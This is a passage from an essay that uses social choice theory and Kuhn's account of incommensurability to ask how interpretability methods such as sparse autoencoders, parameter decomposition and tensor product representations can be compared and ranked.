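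Okasha accepts that this condition is too strong for theory choice, but says that restricting the rankings is not enough to remove the threat, because impossibility results also hold for many restricted sets. He reports a partial answer from John Weymark for two criteria, where one criterion's ranking is fixed and neither allows ties. An acceptable rule then exists, but among any three theories, one criterion alone decides the order of at least one pair.

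Morreau proves a related impossibility for neutral rules, which treat any two pairs of theories alike whenever the criteria rank both pairs in the same way. If every possible pattern of rankings for three theories occurs somewhere, even for a different three each time, no neutral rule meets both the Pareto and non-dictatorship conditions. Majority voting is neutral, so it must sometimes fail to return a consistent ranking in a benchmark with enough variety among its methods. Average rank is not neutral, because the order it gives two methods can depend on a third.

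How fixed simplicity is depends on what researchers are ranking. A trained SAE has a fixed number of latents, though its L0 changes with the text. If researchers are comparing SAEs and neurons as general methods, which is simpler can change with the network or task.

A restriction on the rankings helps only if it rules out those that produce cycles. Suppose simplicity always reverses the accuracy ranking. The two criteria then cancel out on every pair of methods, so fruitfulness alone decides the result and majority voting can't produce a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues examine a milder restriction called single-peakedness. It requires that the methods can be ordered along a line so that each criterion ranks one method highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. With three methods and no ties, at least one method then never comes last. In the invented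 case, every method comes last once, which makes the cycle possible.

Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on HELM MMLU and found that 1,426 were single-peaked for all 57 subjects. Researchers can therefore avoid cycles in many cases, and they can check for single-peakedness before they vote.

### Dominance and its silence

One explanation dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Checking for dominance doesn't require weighting the criteria or putting them on a common scale, and adding a third explanation cannot change the result. In *AxBench*, for example, difference in means beat SAE latents at both detecting and steering concepts, so it dominates them on those two tasks.

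Dominance often doesn't settle which method is better. If we add a criterion for working without labelled examples, difference in means no longer dominates. In the table with N, F and P, no method dominates any other. If two methods were equally likely to win on each of several independent criteria, the chance of one dominating the other would be 25% with three criteria and under 1% with eight. Real criteria often favour the same method, so dominance is more common than this, but adding criteria still makes it less likely.

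A rule that uses only dominance avoids Arrow's result because it leaves some pairs of methods unranked. Leaving them unranked seems acceptable when the evidence is divided. In *Rational theory choice*, Bradley (2013) argues more generally that a suitably nuanced view of scientific rationality avoids Okasha's conclusion.

When neither explanation dominates, researchers can still report the exchange rate at which their preference would change. In the earlier example, N has a loss 0.2 lower than F's but uses 200 more units, so it lowers the loss by 0.001 per extra unit. Anyone who requires exactly that reduction should be indifferent between them, and anyone who would accept a smaller one should choose N. Reporting the rate shows readers what they are disagreeing about, but not which rate is right.

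### What benchmarks do in practice

Most machine-learning benchmarks rank systems by their average score. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) warns that a system can rank first this way because of a few unusual tasks, and proposes eight alternatives based on rankings. Gordienko and colleagues add that averaging makes sense only if the differences between scores are meaningful, which may not be true for criteria such as interpretability.

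Interpretability benchmarks combine some scores and keep others separate. *SAEBench* reports eight measures, and MIB has separate tracks for circuits and causal variables. Even within a track, the ranking can depend on how scores are summarised. On MIB's colour questions, SAE latents averaged 58% across Llama's layers and principal components averaged 53%, but when each method was judged at its best layer, principal components scored 74% and SAE latents 65%.

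*AxBench* combines its three steering ratings in a harmonic mean, so an answer rated 1, 1 and 1 scores 1, while one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. An ordinary average would reverse their order, giving 1 and 1.33. The harmonic mean is sensible if an answer is useless without the concept or without fluency, but it also assumes that a rating of 1 means the same on all three scales.

The work on Arrow's theorem for machine-learning benchmarks also applies to these comparisons, because Gordienko and colleagues' framework covers any finite set of alternatives scored on several criteria. In interpretability benchmarks, the criteria may not rank every pair of methods, because some methods have no score on some measures. For example, a method that does not reconstruct activations has no reconstruction error. Some measures are also unreliable, as Chanin's tests showed, and a voting rule would count their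 rankings the same as those from reliable measures.

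## Where the methods share neither target nor vocabulary

Any rule for combining scores assumes that the criteria apply to all the explanations being compared. Kuhn's best-known reason for doubting this is incommensurability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* describes as the thesis that theories from different periods suffer from deep failures of comparability. The word comes from geometry, where two lengths are incommensurable if no unit fits a whole number of times into both, as with the side and diagonal of a square. We can still compare these lengths, because the diagonal is between 1.41 and 1.42 times as long as the side. Kuhn later used this example to insist that incommensurable theories can be compared too.

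The philosopher Howard Sankey divides Kuhn's account of incommensurability into early and late positions. At first, Kuhn held that incommensurable theories differ in their standards, in what their supporters observe and in the meaning of their terms. He seemed to suggest that supporters of rival theories could not communicate and had no neutral experience or objective standard to appeal to. He later restricted the idea to differences of meaning. Methods that explain activations and methods that explain weights differ in all three of the ways Kuhn first described.

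### Different standards, observations and meanings

An SAE or a transcoder meets its own standard if a few active latents reproduce the activations. Parameter decomposition also requires its components to add up to the network's weights. Suppose a layer doubles two positive numbers, which happen to be equal in every input. Its weight matrix is the sum of two rank-one matrices (a semicolon separates the rows):

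(2 0; 0 2) = (1 1; 1 1) + (1 −1; −1 1)

The first matrix on the right turns the input (3, 3) into (6, 6), just as the layer does. A transcoder with one latent can compute this, so its explanation is complete by the activation standard. It is incomplete by the weight standard because it omits the second matrix, even though that matrix turns (3, 3) into (0, 0) and so has no effect on these inputs. Supporters of the two standards could therefore agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether the explanation is complete.

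The second difference concerns observation. Shapere (1998) explains in *Incommensurability* that, on Kuhn's early view, a scientific revolution changes even what counts as an observation or a fact. Hu and colleagues make a milder claim about interpretability: what researchers observe depends partly on the operations and assumptions behind the measurement, so measurements are not neutral. One of their examples is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. Its results can vary with how the researcher alters the prompt and which score they use.

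The word "active" also means different things in these methods. Latents are counted as active based on the current activations, while subcomponents are counted as active based on a second network's prediction of what removing them would do.

Joshi and colleagues compare this dependence on tools to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. But someone who owns a scale can borrow a magnet, and researchers who work with latents can run ablations on weights, so a difference in tools need not stop the two sides from sharing their data.

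Differences of meaning are harder to remove. The standard example is "mass". According to Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, it means such different things in Newton's and Einstein's physics that the two concepts cannot be compared. In interpretability, the clearest case is "feature". Joshi and colleagues list four things that researchers call features: neurons, directions in activation space, elements of an SAE's dictionary and parts of circuits. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) proposes a fifth meaning, "properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms". Mechanisms here are parameter components, so this definition treats them as basic and features as secondary.

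Sharkey's definition changes which things count as features. Suppose a network places the days of the week around a circle, and a single mechanism adds days by turning the circle. An SAE might find seven latents, one per day, but under Sharkey's definition, the days form one two-dimensional feature. Sutter and colleagues' thought experiment includes a gender neuron that no later part of the network uses. Gender is a feature there if a feature is a direction that encodes something, but not under Sharkey's definition, because the weights that compute it could be removed without changing any output. Two researchers who agree about everything in the network could therefore disagree about whether it has a gender feature.

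### Waves and a crisis

Sharkey's definition is part of an argument about the history of the field. In Kuhn's account, scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards. Results that the paradigm cannot explain, called anomalies, build up until there is a crisis, and consensus may then shift to a new paradigm. Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of intelligence through networks of simple units, although researchers often call the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has no paradigm yet. It took from them the idea that representations are distributed over many neurons and the practice of disabling a part to see what changes.

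Within this paradigm, Sharkey describes smaller ones that he calls waves:

- The first wave, from about 2012 to 2021, looked for interpretable structure in image-recognition networks, often in single neurons. Polysemantic neurons were the anomaly that led to its crisis.
- The second wave began in 2022 with work on superposition, and its main tools are SAEs and similar methods.

Sharkey thinks the second wave entered its own crisis in 2025. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Small dictionaries miss features, while large ones contain features that can be divided further. The theory does not explain why features have the geometric arrangement they do, and it is unclear what it means for a representation to span several layers or heads. Results on practical tasks are mixed, and he calls the negative findings of Smith and colleagues the last straw.

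Sharkey suggests that parameter decomposition could resolve these anomalies. Latents can keep getting more numerous and sparser, whereas components can be divided only so far because they must add up to fixed weights. A representation that spans several heads would be described as a mechanism whose weights lie in several heads. Sharkey's own team develops the method, and he says it was not yet robust or scalable enough to show any of this in practice.

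Kuhn's theory allows for such small revolutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*, he thought they could occur in specialties with as few as 25 members, and that large paradigms contain smaller ones. But he also thought that a field normally has only one paradigm at a time, with competitors overlapping only in rare periods of crisis. The waves don't fit that pattern neatly. Arora and colleagues returned to neurons, the units of the first wave, and found that they did nearly as well as latents in a test designed for circuits. Neurons are therefore still a serious competitor, although Sharkey's history treats them as superseded.

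Among the commenters who objected, the researcher Adam Shai replaced "parameter decomposition" with "activation decomposition" in Sharkey's text and found that much of the argument still worked. He asked why decomposing parameters is so different if mechanisms can equally well be circuits of latents. Sharkey replied that he had never called parameter decomposition a new paradigm or even a new wave, and that it keeps most of the second wave's ideas. This concession makes incommensurability less likely, since methods that share most of their ideas should share most of their vocabulary.

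Another objection concerns Sharkey's claim that no mechanism can be missing if the components add up to the weights. A reader of *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* pointed out that researchers might explain many components and be left with a large one they cannot explain. This seems right, because in the example of the doubled numbers, one could start with any matrix and add the remainder needed to match the weights. The sum is informative only if researchers can also remove the remainder without changing the output.

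A third commenter asked what happens if two unrelated mechanisms need the same weight at full strength. If the weight is 1, the two components cannot each contain the full 1, because they would add up to 2. The commenter worried that with many such overlaps, the only valid decomposition would be a single component containing the whole network. The shared weight could instead have its own component that is switched on for both mechanisms. But then neither mechanism would correspond to exactly one component, which is the match the method is meant to provide.

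Others questioned the history. One noted that the supposedly neuroscientific ideas date from decades when neuroscience and AI were closely mixed, and that nearly every science disables parts to see what happens. Another complained that Sharkey leaves out explainable AI, an older field that had already found similar weaknesses in its own methods. Sharkey says mechanistic interpretability could count as pre-paradigmatic if seen as a branch of machine learning instead of neuroscience.

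One commenter prefers to say that the field "lacks good paradigms". On this view, a good paradigm explains the existing data, applies widely and gives later work something to build on. The mathematical description of how a transformer's attention heads combine does well on all three counts, but it produces large matrices that still need interpreting. The hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions does worse, because researchers who fail to find a direction can always blame their data. The commenter's view fits the evidence better than the idea that the field has moved through successive paradigms. It also suggests that the methods are hard to compare because none of them has a theory precise enough to contradict the others.

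### How far one account translates into another

Interpretability researchers have an advantage over the scientists in Kuhn's examples because they can read every weight and activation and rerun the network on any input. Supporters of latents and of parameter components can therefore check each other's numbers and repeat each other's experiments. They can also test whether different units carry the same causal variable, if they agree on which maps to allow.

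The most ambitious attempt to connect the methods is *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026), which tries to explain why several of them work. It starts from a problem with treating an activation vector as a sum of concepts. Ignoring the verb, if "cats" is (2, 1) and "dogs" is (1, 3), then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both sum to (3, 4), so the sum shows which animals are present but not which one is chasing the other.

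Their solution is the tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. Each word is a filler, and each position in the structure is a role with its own vector. Multiplying a filler vector by a role vector gives a matrix. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), the subject goes in the first column and the object in the second:

cats chase dogs: (2 1; 1 3),  dogs chase cats: (1 2; 3 1)

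The matrices now differ, and reading the first column recovers the subject. In a real network the arrangement may be stretched and rotated, so the full hypothesis about an activation vector h is

h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where f is a filler, r is its role, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and W and b are a matrix and a vector that the researcher fits to the network. The sum is written out as one long list before W multiplies it.

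Zhang and McCoy derive four methods from this formula:

- Additive analogies work because replacing "actor" with "chef" as the subject always adds the same vector to h, whatever the rest of the sentence is.
- A linear probe for the subject works by undoing W, reading out the subject role and comparing the result with the known fillers.
- An SAE can have one latent for each pair of filler and role, such as "actor as subject".
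- Activation patching works because the copied activations put a different filler in the same role.

The researchers tested the derivations on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", using three language models and three models that turn text into vectors. They built SAEs from the fitted formula, without training them in the usual way. Averaged over the six models, these SAEs explained 96% of the variance in the activations, compared with 98% for ordinary SAEs. Their latents also matched the known pairs of word and role much better than those of ordinary SAEs. In a patching experiment, the researchers calculated the change in activations from the formula instead of copying it from another run. The effects on the three language models' answers were almost identical to those of ordinary patching, with correlations above 0.999.

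This is good evidence that methods with different vocabularies can describe the same structure. The sentences used 77 occupations, each of which could be subject or object, and 5 verbs, giving 159 word-role pairs. An SAE with a latent for every pair would treat "actor as subject" and "actor as object" as separate units. The formula needs only 82 filler vectors and 3 role vectors, and it shows what those two units have in common, which a list of latents does not. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* argues that language models are unlikely to store each pair separately, because doing so would require far too many concepts.

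The translation has limits. All the sentences had the same structure, and the researchers chose the roles by hand. In the language models, the formula itself explained as little as about 60% of the variance, although the SAEs built from it did much better, probably because they take the real activations as input. The most important limit for the dispute over units is that all four methods analyse or edit activations. Zhang and McCoy did not derive parameter components from the formula, so their result connects methods on only one side of Sharkey's divide.

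Rival theories of structure can also be tested against each other. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in problems about relations between named entities, a name and its role combine by addition. The difference between two names is then the same in every role, so two names in two roles form a parallelogram, whereas in a tensor product the difference generally depends on the role. The findings need not conflict. The additive account has a separate row of activations for each entity, so adding a name to a role in one row cannot confuse it with the entity in another, while Zhang and McCoy were explaining how a single vector can represent a whole sentence. Researchers could test both formulas on the same activations to determine which fits better.

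A unit may also be real but part of something larger. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) mentions earlier work on a transformer trained to multiply, whose representations of digits looked like separate directions but on closer examination formed a pentagonal prism. A list of those directions would be accurate but would leave out how they fit together.

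### What a translation can lose

Even an accurate translation can leave out what one side regards as the explanation. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues' query subcomponent for recent tokens is spread over several heads. A researcher who explains networks in terms of heads could divide it into one piece per head and describe each piece correctly. These descriptions would reproduce every number but omit the original discovery, that the pieces belong to one mechanism. Information is also lost when translating heads into subcomponents, because a head computes one set of attention weights from everything written into it, and a list of the subcomponents that pass through it does not show how they combine.

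In 1974, Donald Davidson objected to the idea of untranslatable schemes. If we could translate nothing that another group said, he argued, we would have no grounds for thinking that they were speaking a language, let alone that they held a rival theory. And if we can describe how two schemes differ, we must already have a language that can describe both. Kuhn himself explained the science of the past in modern terms. Davidson's argument is a strong objection to total incommensurability, and the dispute over "feature" illustrates it, because we can state both definitions in ordinary English and say where they disagree.

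Kuhn replied in the 1980s that translating a language is different from learning it. A historian can learn how chemists used the word "phlogiston" and teach it to others without finding a modern term that could replace it in every sentence. He also argued that translation fails only for small groups of connected terms, while most of the language stays the same. On this view, the historian, like a bilingual speaker, can understand both theories and compare their predictions but cannot always restate one in the words of the other.

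By the early 1990s, Kuhn had a more exact account of when translation fails. He held that two kinds in a working scientific vocabulary cannot share members unless one kind contains the other. Ptolemy counted Mars and the sun as planets but not the earth, while Copernicus counted Mars and the earth but not the sun. The two kinds overlap and neither contains the other, so an astronomer cannot add Ptolemy's "planet" to Copernicus's vocabulary.

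Heads and attention subcomponents also overlap. One subcomponent can cover parts of several heads, and one head can contain parts of many subcomponents. But overlap alone is not a serious barrier. Both kinds of unit can be located in the network's weights, just as a map can show both postal districts and electoral constituencies. Kuhn's problem arises only when each side claims that its division is the one the network follows. Even then, a researcher who has learned both vocabularies can look for inputs on which the two claims lead to different predictions. This supports Davidson's point that the methods are not isolated from each other, as well as Kuhn's that comparing them does not require a word-for-word translation.

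### Whether one unit is right

Researchers who understand both vocabularies may still disagree about what they are trying to find. A realist about mechanisms thinks there is a fact about how a network divides into parts, and that a unit is right if it matches one of those parts. Sharkey comes close to this view when he says it seems reasonable to call a set of components the network's mechanisms if they add up to its weights, as few as possible are used on each input, and each one is simple. On this view, a comparison should look for signs that a method has found something already there, for example by testing it on networks whose mechanisms are known.

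The main difficulty for realism is underdetermination. Méloux and colleagues' two XOR algorithms matched the same network perfectly, and VPD finds noticeably different subcomponents when started from a different seed. Realists can add conditions, such as simplicity, until only one answer is left, but they then face the question, raised by Norton's view, of whether the network is simple in that sense.

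Joshi and colleagues describe a weaker realism that applies to structure instead of individual units. Two sets of latents may describe the same relations, just as Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same geometry. On this view, researchers should compare what stays the same under a change of description, such as the plane that two SAEs divide up differently. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' results well, but it requires deciding which changes of description are harmless. If every reversible transformation is allowed, the raw activations and a rotated version of them have the same structure, and the question of units is left unanswered. The two XOR algorithms also remain a problem because they differ in structure, not only in coordinates.

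Instrumentalists use a unit without claiming that it is real. Joshi and colleagues connect this attitude with constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a good theory only has to be right about what we can observe. An instrumentalist can use SAE latents to predict and steer a model while remaining neutral about whether the model has those concepts. If two units predict the same observations and support the same interventions equally well, an instrumentalist can compare them only on convenience.

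This accurately describes how people use many interpretability tools, but it depends on which observations count. Joshi and colleagues cite a study which found that how easily a probe can read a property from a model's activations is a poor guide to how much the model depends on that property. A probe could therefore be good enough for predicting labels but not for predicting the effects of interventions. Van Fraassen's distinction is also awkward to apply to a network, because every weight and activation is observable. People can still disagree about how to group them, and an instrumentalist who demands correct predictions for every possible intervention on those weights asks for almost as much as a realist.

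Méloux and colleagues also discuss pluralism, the view that different units can be right for different purposes. For example, editing a fact may require weight components, while monitoring a conversation may require directions in activation space. A pluralist would therefore rank units separately for each purpose and not choose a best unit overall.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Feyerabend had a different reason to keep several theories. He thought scientists might need an incommensurable alternative to discover that an established theory is wrong. His example was Brownian motion, the random movement of tiny particles in a fluid. Einstein predicted its behavior from the theory that matter consists of atoms, and confirming his predictions supported that theory. Weight-based methods could similarly suggest experiments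 that nobody studying latents would have thought of, even if latents remained the better unit for most purposes.

Pluralism risks excusing any failure, because a supporter whose unit does worse on a test can always say afterwards that the unit was meant for another purpose. Researchers can guard against this by stating the purpose before the test. Pluralism also does not help with the two XOR algorithms, which serve the same purpose.

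Hu and colleagues' advice to treat the unit as a hypothesis is compatible with all of these positions. They suggest testing a proposed unit against units at neighbouring levels. For example, neuroscientists studying the prefrontal cortex found that they could still read task variables from a population of neurons after leaving out the neurons that responded selectively to those variables, so populations were worth studying as well as single neurons. In artificial networks, however, some individual neurons have a clear meaning and affect behaviour when researchers change them. The best unit may differ from one behaviour to the next, so researchers comparing units have to start with a particular behaviour and test whether each unit is enough to explain it.

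The brain example has the same weakness as a probe, because the brain may not use everything that researchers can read from it. Rejecting single neurons as the unit would require showing that the remaining population guides behaviour.

No experiment tests a unit by itself. When VPD did poorly in Cao and colleagues' larger models, the cause could have been the idea of weight components, VPD's way of finding them, or the training settings. Similarly, when an SAE does poorly, a better one might still have found the right directions. Supporters can protect any unit by blaming the method, so their hypothesis becomes testable only when they say in advance which method they would accept as a fair trial and what result would change their minds. This is demanding, but less so than the alternatives, because the two sides can agree on a trial without first agreeing on whether features or mechanisms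 are real.
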